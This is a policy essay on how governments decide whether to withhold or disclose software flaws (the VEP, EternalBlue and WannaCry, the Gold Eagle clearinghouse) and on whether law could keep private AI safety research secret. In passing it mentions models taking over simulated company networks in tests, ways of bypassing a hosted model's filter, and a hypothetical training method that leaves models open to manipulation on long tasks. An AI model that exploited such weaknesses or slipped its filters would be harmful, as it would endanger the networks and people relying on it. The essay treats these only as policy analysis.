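The US government settles these conflicts through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). An "equity" here is an agency's stake in the decision. The White House published the rules in November 2017, partly in response to allegations that major cyberattacks had used flaws the government was withholding, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* (2017). They work roughly like this:

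1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies, and any of them can claim a stake.
3. The agencies with a stake try to agree. If they can't, an Equities Review Board votes, and an agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the software's maker, within seven business days where possible. If the government keeps the flaw, it must reconsider a year later, as The Washington Times (2017) reported.

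The board's ten members are the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the White House budget office, and the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy. The health department has no permanent seat, so hospitals will usually depend on Homeland Security to represent them.

The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely an attacker is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these against the flaw's value for spying, police work or military operations, and asks whether another method would work instead. It also considers the government's relations with companies and allies.

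The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosing a flaw the default for agencies, "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. The board that reviews flaws therefore has to weigh the harm from withholding them, which an official who classifies an ordinary document doesn't have to do.

The public can't see how often agencies follow the default. The U.S. Code requires a yearly classified report to the congressional intelligence committees on how many flaws agencies submitted for review, how many they disclosed and how many they excluded from review. The exclusions cover some sensitive operations and agreements with partners. An unclassified appendix must give the total number disclosed.

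The US government disclosed 39 software flaws in the fiscal year that ended in September 2023, according to Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. These were the first such figures to become public, and Senator Ron Wyden published them as the Biden administration was leaving office. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* lists 29 of the flaws as new submissions and 10 as flaws from earlier years that the government had reconsidered. So about a quarter of the disclosures came after a delay, during which the software's makers could not fix the flaw unless somebody else told them about it. ODNI lists the number of flaws that companies are known to have patched as "unknown".

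Without knowing how many flaws were under review, readers can't tell whether 39 disclosures represent nearly everything the government finds or only a tenth of it. In 2015 the NSA claimed to have disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say how long it had used them before disclosing them.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network. It let an attacker run programs on somebody else's computer without a password. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and one compared it to "fishing with dynamite" because it brought in so much intelligence. The agency warned Microsoft only after it learned that somebody had stolen the tool. Events then moved quickly:

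- **14 March 2017:** Microsoft released a patch for the versions of Windows it still supported.
- **14 April:** A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online.
- **12 May:** Attackers, whom the American and British governments later identified as North Korean, released WannaCry. It used EternalBlue to copy itself from computer to computer, scrambled the files on each one and demanded a ransom.
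- **27 June:** Attackers released NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence.

WannaCry hit computers in more than 150 countries. A British security researcher limited its spread by registering a web address that the program checked before running, which switched most copies off. Estimates of the worldwide cost range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion. The White House estimated NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion, but NotPetya could also use stolen passwords to get into patched machines, so only part of that sum is due to the flaw.

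Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts and infected another 603 health organisations, nearly all of them family doctors' practices. Officials identified almost 7,000 cancelled appointments, and the health service estimated the total at more than 19,000. In five areas, patients had to travel further to an emergency department. The health department later put the cost at £92 million, most of which went on repairing computer systems.

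However, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw 59 days before WannaCry. The health service's technology agency had told hospitals in March and April to install it. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. The auditors concluded that the organisations could have protected themselves with fairly simple steps. Before the attack, inspectors had assessed cybersecurity at 88 trusts, and none had passed.

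WannaCry exploited a fixable flaw after the NSA had built a reliable attack tool for it, lost the tool, and left everyone else about two months to protect their computers. Earlier disclosure would probably have helped a good deal. If the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, hospitals would have had around five years to install the patch or replace the computer, and the agency would have had much less reason to keep a tool that someone could steal. Windows XP machines would also have received the patch through normal updates, since Microsoft supported XP until April 2014. But some hospitals that ignored two warnings in 2017 might have ignored earlier ones too, and the intelligence the agency gathered in those five years may have prevented other harm, though nobody outside the agency can measure how much.

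An agency can also lose a secret by using it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of tools from the same collection since March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt the tools after observing an attack. An agency that reviews each year whether to keep a flaw secret would miss this kind of loss unless it noticed that its target had learned from the attack.

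### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

An agency does little harm by withholding a flaw if it guards the flaw well and nobody else would ever have found it. Two studies from 2017 produced quite different estimates of how often other people find the same flaw.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND got access to about 200 flaws that a private research group had found and turned into working attacks between 2002 and 2016. They checked which ones other people had since made public. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used software makers' records instead. They counted how many of more than 4,300 flaws in popular products, such as Chrome, Firefox and Android, had more than one independent discoverer.

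| | RAND | Herr, Schneier and Morris |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | About 200 that a private group kept secret | More than 4,300 that people reported |
| What counted as rediscovery | Somebody else made the flaw public | A second person reported it independently |
| Rediscovered within a year | About 5.7% | About 15–20% |
| Out of 200 withheld flaws | About 11 | 30 to 40 |

Part of the gap comes from who was looking. Browser makers pay outsiders for flaws, so many people search the same code with similar tools, while RAND's collection included software that attracted less attention. The private group also wanted attacks that would last, so it had a reason to prefer flaws that others would overlook. The gap also depends on how a second discovery is defined. RAND's method would miss one if two spy agencies found the same flaw and both kept quiet. A software maker's records can show a second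 discovery before the flaw becomes public, but they also miss anyone who never reports it.

An agency's collection of flaws probably resembles the private group's, which favours the lower figure. But agencies also want flaws in the most popular products, where Herr and colleagues found more duplicates. For 200 flaws in 2017, 11 to 40 duplicates a year seems a reasonable guess.

Most of those rediscoveries would not have led to attacks, because the people in the Harvard records reported the flaws they found and the software makers could fix them. Criminals and foreign spies rarely report anything, so neither study can measure how often they found the same flaws, which is what a hospital would most like to know.

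### When AI finds flaws in bulk

Both studies were done when finding a serious flaw usually took a skilled person. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, the main limits are now checking reports, maintainers' time and how quickly users can apply patches, rather than finding flaws. Project Glasswing's large backlog of unpatched flaws fits this, although Aspen Digital cautions that Anthropic did not release the raw data behind the project's first results.

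An agency with a good model could now hold 2,000 flaws where it once held 200. Even at the 2017 rediscovery rates, other people would find about 114 to 400 of them within a year. The true rate is probably higher, because many people can search the same code with similar models. If rival models found half of the agency's flaws, the number would be 1,000.

The evidence for a higher rate is only indirect. Anthropic's public ledger listed 1,654 duplicates by November, but the total doesn't show how many came from a different model or a human researcher. When the government launched Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws, in July, a senior official said one of its purposes was to stop people from wasting effort on the same flaws. That suggests officials expected a lot of overlap. A proper study would give several models the same code and count how many of the flaws each found independently.

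The shortage of people to write patches gives agencies a new argument for secrecy, but it doesn't justify withholding the worst flaws. If a volunteer project can fix four serious flaws a month and receives 20 reports a month, its backlog grows by 192 in a year, and an official might reasonably ask what difference one more report would make. But the flaws spies find most useful tend to be easy to exploit and present in widely used software, so maintainers should fix those first. The backlog is a good reason for agencies to send reports in order of urgency, with a proposed patch attached.

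Maintainers can usually handle a serious flaw through coordinated disclosure. The person who finds it tells whoever can fix it, and tells the public after a set time, often 90 days. The flaw stays secret while the maintainers work on a repair. When an agency withholds a flaw for its own use, the flaw also stays secret, but nobody who knows about it is working on a repair.

A case from October 2026 shows how little time defenders get once a flaw is public. Researchers had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by up to 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation announced on 20 October that a patch was coming and released it the next day. According to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* (2026), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had seen thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the hours before the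 public announcement. The number rose to tens of thousands within 45 minutes of the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and eventually millions.

Both sides can use these numbers. The early attempts mean that somebody outside the repair effort already knew enough to try an attack, so waiting longer would have left every site open to them. But the announcement also brought in far more attackers. CrowdStrike, a security company, had still seen no successful attack by 23 October, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies to Fix Critical PHP* (2026), because an attacker had to adapt the published code to each target's setup.

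Federal agencies had until 29 October to install the patch, three days after CISA added the flaws to its list of those being exploited. That deadline doesn't bind a private hospital. If an organisation's version of PHP was too old for the patch, CISA told it to take those systems offline until it could upgrade. That would be hard for a clinic that books appointments through one of them.

### Gold Eagle

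Gold Eagle is the government's main response to the large number of software flaws. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to set it up within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The text in the Federal Register also requires Gold Eagle to find and check flaws itself and coordinate the distribution of patches.

The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, about two weeks late. It sits in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. It takes reports through VINCE, a website that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute already ran for coordinated disclosure. Anyone can report a flaw there, anonymously if they like, and the site later publishes flaws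 with suggested fixes (Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026)). A small software company could therefore use Gold Eagle without being a partner.

It is hard to tell what the clearinghouse has achieved. When it opened, the White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no numbers. Officials also declined to name the companies involved, Hadas Gold reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026). A month later, experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) were still unsure how much it would help. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, thought it could be valuable if it checked reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. But she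 said the team behind VINCE lacked the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months.

Alex Stamos, a security executive, saw no need for the clearinghouse. He wanted the government to restaff CISA, the agency Congress had given this job, and thought private companies were already coordinating well. His company sells AI coding security, so he isn't a neutral judge, but several industry groups had set up similar projects by then. Gold Eagle also can't make anyone install a patch (Mondaq, *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative*, 2026).

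Gathering unpatched flaws in one place is dangerous. Moussouris called the database a "juicy target", since a single break-in could give an attacker flaws from more than a thousand projects. The Shadow Brokers leak, which included EternalBlue, showed that even the NSA could lose such a collection. The clearinghouse could reduce the danger by deleting details once a patch is out and by leaving the most serious flaws with the people fixing them.

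Section 2(d) doesn't specify when an agency may keep secret a flaw that passes through Gold Eagle. It requires the Treasury to consult the NSA, but it neither mentions the VEP nor bars the NSA from using a report before the software's maker has fixed the problem. The 2017 rules presumably still cover flaws that the government discovers itself. It's less clear what happens to a flaw that an AI company finds and submits. Mondaq notes that the announcement didn't specify whether the programme would pass on all its findings in the same way.

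There is no public evidence that anyone has diverted a report for spying, and VINCE's built-in public disclosure would make such a diversion harder to hide. The day after the launch, CISA and the NSA joined British, Dutch and Japanese agencies in publishing guidance on good practice for coordinated disclosure, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). Still, a foreign maintainer who remembers WannaCry might hesitate to report to a system the NSA advises on. The agency would lose little by adopting a written rule that nobody may use submitted flaws for attacks, since the person who reported the flaw could tell the maker anyway.

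In September, lawyers at Wiley Rein warned in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that the 2015 law protecting companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats would expire at the end of the month unless Congress renewed it. Without it, companies would need to look for protection in contracts or other government policies.

Small organisations have meanwhile lost some of the help they would need to act on a warning. On 1 September, Geller (2026) reported in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* that the agency's regional teams would stop offering the six assessments because of staff workload. These included checks of ransomware readiness and dependence on outside suppliers. CISA said it wanted to reduce redundancy and would point organisations to its published security goals instead, according to the Center for Infrastructure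 Security in the Era of AI's *CISA Scraps 6 Free Cybersecurity Assessments for Critical Infrastructure Operators*. A large bank can work from published goals, but a rural water company with one overstretched technician may need somebody to visit and point out which pump controller to disconnect. Experts had already warned in April that staff cuts had left CISA less able to work with the private sector, according to Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026).

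### How far the lesson applies to AI safety research

A finding that a model is dangerous usually has no equivalent of Microsoft's patch. If a secret test shows that a model can take over a poorly defended company network, no single update removes the danger. Utilities have to install patches faster, divide up their networks and watch them more closely. That can take years, and every month of secrecy leaves them less time to prepare. Coordinated disclosure also becomes harder, because no finished patch marks when publication is safe.

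Some findings about a model's dangers include flaws that a company can fix. If the same test turned up 30 unknown flaws in industrial software, the testers could report them to the makers under the usual disclosure rules and publish the model's score immediately. They could handle a method of bypassing a hosted model's filter the same way.

The 2017 rediscovery rates for software flaws probably don't carry over to findings that an AI model is dangerous. A flaw can stay hidden because only one person thought to look in the right place, whereas anyone with a comparable model can repeat a hacking test. This doesn't help a hospital that has no team to run the test.

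Withholding an alignment method is more like withholding the patch than withholding the flaw. An agency can't use the method to break into anyone's computer, so the trade-off behind the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) mostly disappears. The agency would be trying to keep the method from rivals, but it would also keep it from every outside developer whose models could have been safer with it.

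The WannaCry lesson applies best when an agency learns that a common alignment method fails. Suppose the NSA discovered that a popular way of training models leaves them well behaved in short tests but easy to manipulate during long tasks. An attacker could exploit this flaw in several companies' products, and the agency might be tempted to exploit it in a foreign ministry's AI assistant. Developers might have to retrain their models, which could take much longer than the 59 days hospitals had before WannaCry. It would make sense to tell developers first and in private, as long as that included small developers and those who release open-weight models.

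The VEP might cover this last case, because its rules concern flaws in "information systems and technologies", but a model's score on a hacking test isn't a flaw in that sense. Under section 3 of the June order, agencies share such results only "as appropriate", with no stated default of disclosure. Congress could extend the VEP's main features to secret model tests by requiring a presumption of disclosure, a vote for civilian departments and a published yearly count. The board would need to review findings much more often than once a year, though, or a rival could have the same capability before the next review.

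## Whether American law could classify private AI research

Companies and universities do most frontier safety research, and no current law lets the US government classify all of it. Officials can restrict parts of it through contracts, patent applications and export licences, and nuclear-weapons information is secret no matter who produces it. Congress would have to pass a new law to classify the rest, and that law would have to comply with the First Amendment's protections for speech and the press.

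### Contracts and clearances

The simplest way for an agency to classify a company's research is to pay for it. If the Pentagon hires a company to test whether a model resists manipulation, the contract can require the company to protect the results, while its other teams go on publishing.

Clearances can restrict people more than contracts do, because of the agreements cleared people sign. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without the agency's review. The government had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained nothing classified, but he lost because he had signed an agreement to submit his writing for review before publishing it.

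Something similar could happen to an AI company's engineer who gets a clearance to work with the NSA on a model test. If she later writes a paper about a weakness the test found, she may have to show it to officials before publishing, while an uncleared colleague who found the same weakness independently would not. This review requirement could affect more researchers without any new law, because a company that wants to see the government's classified results will need cleared staff.

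### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government silence an inventor who has never worked for it. The procedure is roughly this:

1. The Patent Office screens new applications and shows the sensitive ones to defence agencies.
2. An agency that thinks disclosure would harm national security asks for a secrecy order.
3. The Patent Office withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to reveal the invention.
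4. The order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed indefinitely.

An inventor who obeys a secrecy order can claim compensation, but disobeying it can lead to losing the right to a patent and up to two years in prison.

*Invention Secrecy Activity*, the Federation of American Scientists' table of Patent Office figures, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024. That year the office issued 356 new orders, nearly three times as many as the year before, and cancelled 40. The Navy sponsored 168 of the new orders and the Air Force 113. The NSA, which would probably take the most interest in automated hacking, sponsored two, its first since at least 2020. The table doesn't show how many orders concerned AI.

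Most secrecy orders cover inventions that the government helped to develop (FAS, 2016). Some fall on purely private inventors, including 53 in fiscal year 2007. *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly in 2007* (Aftergood, 2007) called these a "constitutional anomaly" that nobody had successfully challenged in court. The government had not released its criteria for issuing orders when FAS reviewed the 2018 figures, so inventors had little way to predict one.

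The best-known cases involve encryption. In 1978, the year of George Davida's secrecy order, the government also issued one to Carl Nicolai, a Seattle inventor who had applied with some friends to patent a cheap voice scrambler. Nicolai complained publicly, and the government lifted his order before the end of the year.

The Act has a large gap for AI safety research because it applies only to people who seek a patent. It doesn't reach a team that posts its alignment method online without applying for one. American law even lets inventors publish first and apply within a year, although they then lose patent rights in many other countries. The Act also doesn't cover findings about a model's dangers, such as its score on a hacking test, because they aren't inventions.

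### Export licences

Export controls are poorly suited to keeping research secret because they exempt published research, so a researcher can often avoid them by publishing. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog links this exemption to First Amendment values.

The government's use of these rules against Anthropic in June 2026 has not settled how far they go. The Commerce Department relied partly on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. The essay asks what exactly Anthropic would have been exporting. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls the government's letter unprecedented and says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Because the letter restricted models and not papers, even a ruling in the government's favour might have done little to clarify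 how the rules apply to research.

### How the born-secret rule works

The Atomic Energy Act's born-secret rule applies even to private citizens. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a student who works out a bomb design from library books has created Restricted Data. Passing the design on is a crime if the student intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop anyone who is "about to" break the Act.

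Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act could already apply to AI. If a model answers a question with a workable nuclear weapon design, the answer may be Restricted Data even if the model pieced it together from public sources. If the model is open-weight, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data, because users could extract the design and nobody could reliably filter it out. If the model runs on a company's servers, perhaps only its outputs would be Restricted Data.

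A finding about a model's nuclear dangers could therefore be secret without any new law. A company that asks its model a hundred questions about bomb design and saves the correct answers may have collected Restricted Data. The score alone would be much easier to publish, as long as it revealed nothing about the design. Zhang and Henderson want the government to give developers clear thresholds and a way to have their models checked, since small companies can't rely on private conversations with officials. They also wonder whether restricting information is still the right approach if ordinary people can use models to reconstruct such secrets.

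None of this extends to hacking, pathogens or alignment, which are outside the Act's definition.

### *United States v. The Progressive*

Only one court has squarely tested the born-secret rule against the First Amendment. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". Morland, who had no access to classified documents, had read public material and interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons.

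The government sued. It accepted that much of the information was public, but argued that the article explained "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The Pentagon made the same compilation argument in 2026 about its weapons-test reports.

In March, Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction, an order that stops someone from acting while a case continues. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster, though he didn't think it would let anyone build one at home. He also thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear war. Zhang and Henderson point out that once he considered the information dangerous, he largely assumed that the publisher had reason to believe it would injure the country.

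The magazine appealed. Meanwhile, a researcher for the defence found a report containing similar information, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter by an amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that explained much of the design. The government dropped the case because there was no longer a secret to protect, so the appeal court never ruled. *The Progressive* published its article in November.

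Other judges don't have to follow Warren's decision, and nobody knows whether it would have survived the appeal. But it shows that a judge may stop publication over a danger far less immediate than a bomb in someone's garage. The injunction kept the information out of print for only about six months, even though the subject was perhaps the most frightening available.

### *Bernstein* and computer code

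AI researchers often publish code with their papers, so it matters whether code counts as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The government's export rules treated encryption as a weapon, and officials told him he needed a licence to publish the code. He sued in 1995, arguing that he was not free to teach or discuss his own work.

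A district judge agreed that source code, the form that programmers read and write, is speech. A three-judge appeals panel upheld her decision in 1999 by two votes to one. The majority objected that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and gave applicants no proper way to go to court.

*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The appeal court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never produced a decision. The opinion also covered only code that cryptographers use to explain ideas to each other, and left open whether the same protection applies to object code, the machine-readable version.

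Later courts have mostly accepted that source code can be speech but let the government regulate what the code does. In 2008, for instance, an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear-reactor simulation software argued that code is speech, but the court refused to dismiss the charges.

Mark and Scher apply this distinction to AI. They expect courts to protect the algorithms used to train models, because engineers discuss and teach them much as cryptographers discussed Snuffle. They don't expect the same for model weights, because people don't use them to communicate ideas to each other. A paper that explains an alignment method and includes its training code would therefore get much stronger protection than the finished model.

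### Mark and Scher's argument

Classifying a document doesn't by itself stop a newspaper from printing it. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government had to go to court to try to stop *The New York Times* from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher conclude that if Congress let officials classify private AI research, any attempt to stop a researcher from publishing it would be a classic prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it happens. Courts presume such orders are unconstitutional.

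In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court refused to stop publication. Mark and Scher take their test from Justice Potter Stewart, who asked whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. They think an order against AI research would meet that test only with hard evidence, and in 2025 they saw no demonstration that AI could cause destruction on that scale. Government lawyers would have more evidence now, at least about hacking, because UK AISI has since observed models taking over simulated company networks.

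Their second argument is about who may make the rules. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of unclear laws. Mark and Scher find no existing law that clearly lets an agency classify private AI research. The Defense Production Act does not clearly do so, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, and a secrecy rule restricts supply.

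Congress would also have to let the agency move quickly. A major rule normally goes through a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of 30 to 60 days and a second review of up to 90 days. That adds up to seven or eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule or answer the comments. Epoch AI estimates that China lags by seven months on average, so a rival could catch up before the rule took effect. Exemptions for military matters and emergencies might shorten the process.

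The analysis warrants some caution. MIRI published it on its own site as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), noting that Mark did most of the work, that the subject is outside the team's expertise and that the paper is a starting point. Stewart's words come from his separate opinion, so later judges could choose a less strict test. Warren also applied the standard fairly generously.

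Congress could also punish researchers after they publish instead of relying on injunctions to stop them beforehand. The threat of prison would keep many people quiet. Courts would still examine such a law strictly, but they might accept a less immediate danger than they would require for an injunction. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban a charity from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher cite the case in support of licensing models, and a government defending criminal penalties for AI research would surely cite it too.

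### Two papers in court

Suppose Congress passes a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, and officials try to block the publication of two papers. One contains working code, written by a model, that shuts down a common brand of water-pump controller that has no patch. The other describes a training method that makes almost any language model more likely to admit its mistakes.

| What a judge would ask | Attack code for the controller | General alignment method |
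|---|---|---|
| Who would be hurt, and how? | Towns whose pumps stop | Hard to say without predicting what a rival state would do |
| How soon? | Perhaps within hours | Years, if ever |
| Could a narrower order work? | Yes, the team could publish everything except the code | Hardly, because the method is the paper |
| What would secrecy cost? | Little, if the manufacturer gets the code | Other developers' models stay less honest |

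The government could well win the first case. It could name the towns at risk and bring an engineer to demonstrate the attack. Its argument would weaken once utilities had installed the manufacturer's patch, or if someone else had already posted similar code. The argument would also be weaker for a paper that reported only the model's success rate.

In the second case, the government would have to argue that a rival would read the paper, that the rival wouldn't soon have found the method itself, that the method would make its military AI significantly more useful, and that it would then use that AI to harm Americans. Even if each step were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 41%. Stewart asked whether the damage would "surely" follow. The researchers could also call experts to testify that publication makes Americans safer because a rival's unreliable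 AI endangers everyone, which no comparable witness could say about the attack code.

A law against all alignment methods would cover the second paper, but it would also restrict far more speech than national security requires, because those methods range from classroom exercises to unpublished company techniques. Congress could limit the law to methods that also make models much more capable. Officials would then have to prove that the paper's method does this, and the harm would still be distant.

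### Proposals since 2026

No bill or agency action from 2026 described here would give officials a general power to classify private AI research. The closest is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), a proposed change to the annual defence bill that Representative Pat Harrigan offered in June. It would have the Pentagon plan how to limit the spread of highly advanced AI, "potentially drawing from" the Energy Department's methods for handling Restricted Data, and prepare strategies to protect model weights and the "core insights" behind advanced systems. Because the amendment only calls for study and planning, a university could still publish its research if the amendment became law. It does show that at least one member of Congress is considering the nuclear model.

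Other proposals would make companies tell the government more:

- Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in July. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), an unofficial summary, developers would have to give the NSA a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available.
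- Another Senate bill, S. 2938, would set up classified testing at the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to a summary by Congress Docket.
- The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and undergo outside audits twice a year, as Tech Policy Press (2026) reported.

The first two could increase the government's secret knowledge about private models, but judging by these summaries, they would not make a company's own paper classified.

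Some researchers want much wider restrictions under a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the Invention Secrecy Act and the Atomic Energy Act as precedents, and would prohibit some research that makes AI more capable without using more computing power. The proposed restrictions target the development of superintelligence, not safety findings. A treaty wouldn't remove the First Amendment problem, because American courts don't let treaties override constitutional rights.

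### The United Kingdom

The British government could go further if Parliament agreed, because British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament. They can only declare that it breaches human rights, and the right to free expression allows restrictions that are necessary for national security. But under existing law, ministers have about the same limited powers as American officials. The Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly binds officials, government contractors and people whom ministers have formally notified. The Patents Act 1977 allows secrecy orders on patent applications, and the Export Control Act 2002 protects ordinary scientific communication unless restricting it is necessary. A London company that paid for its own alignment research could therefore normally publish it. UK AISI is part of the government, so ministers could stop it from publishing its test results without a new law.
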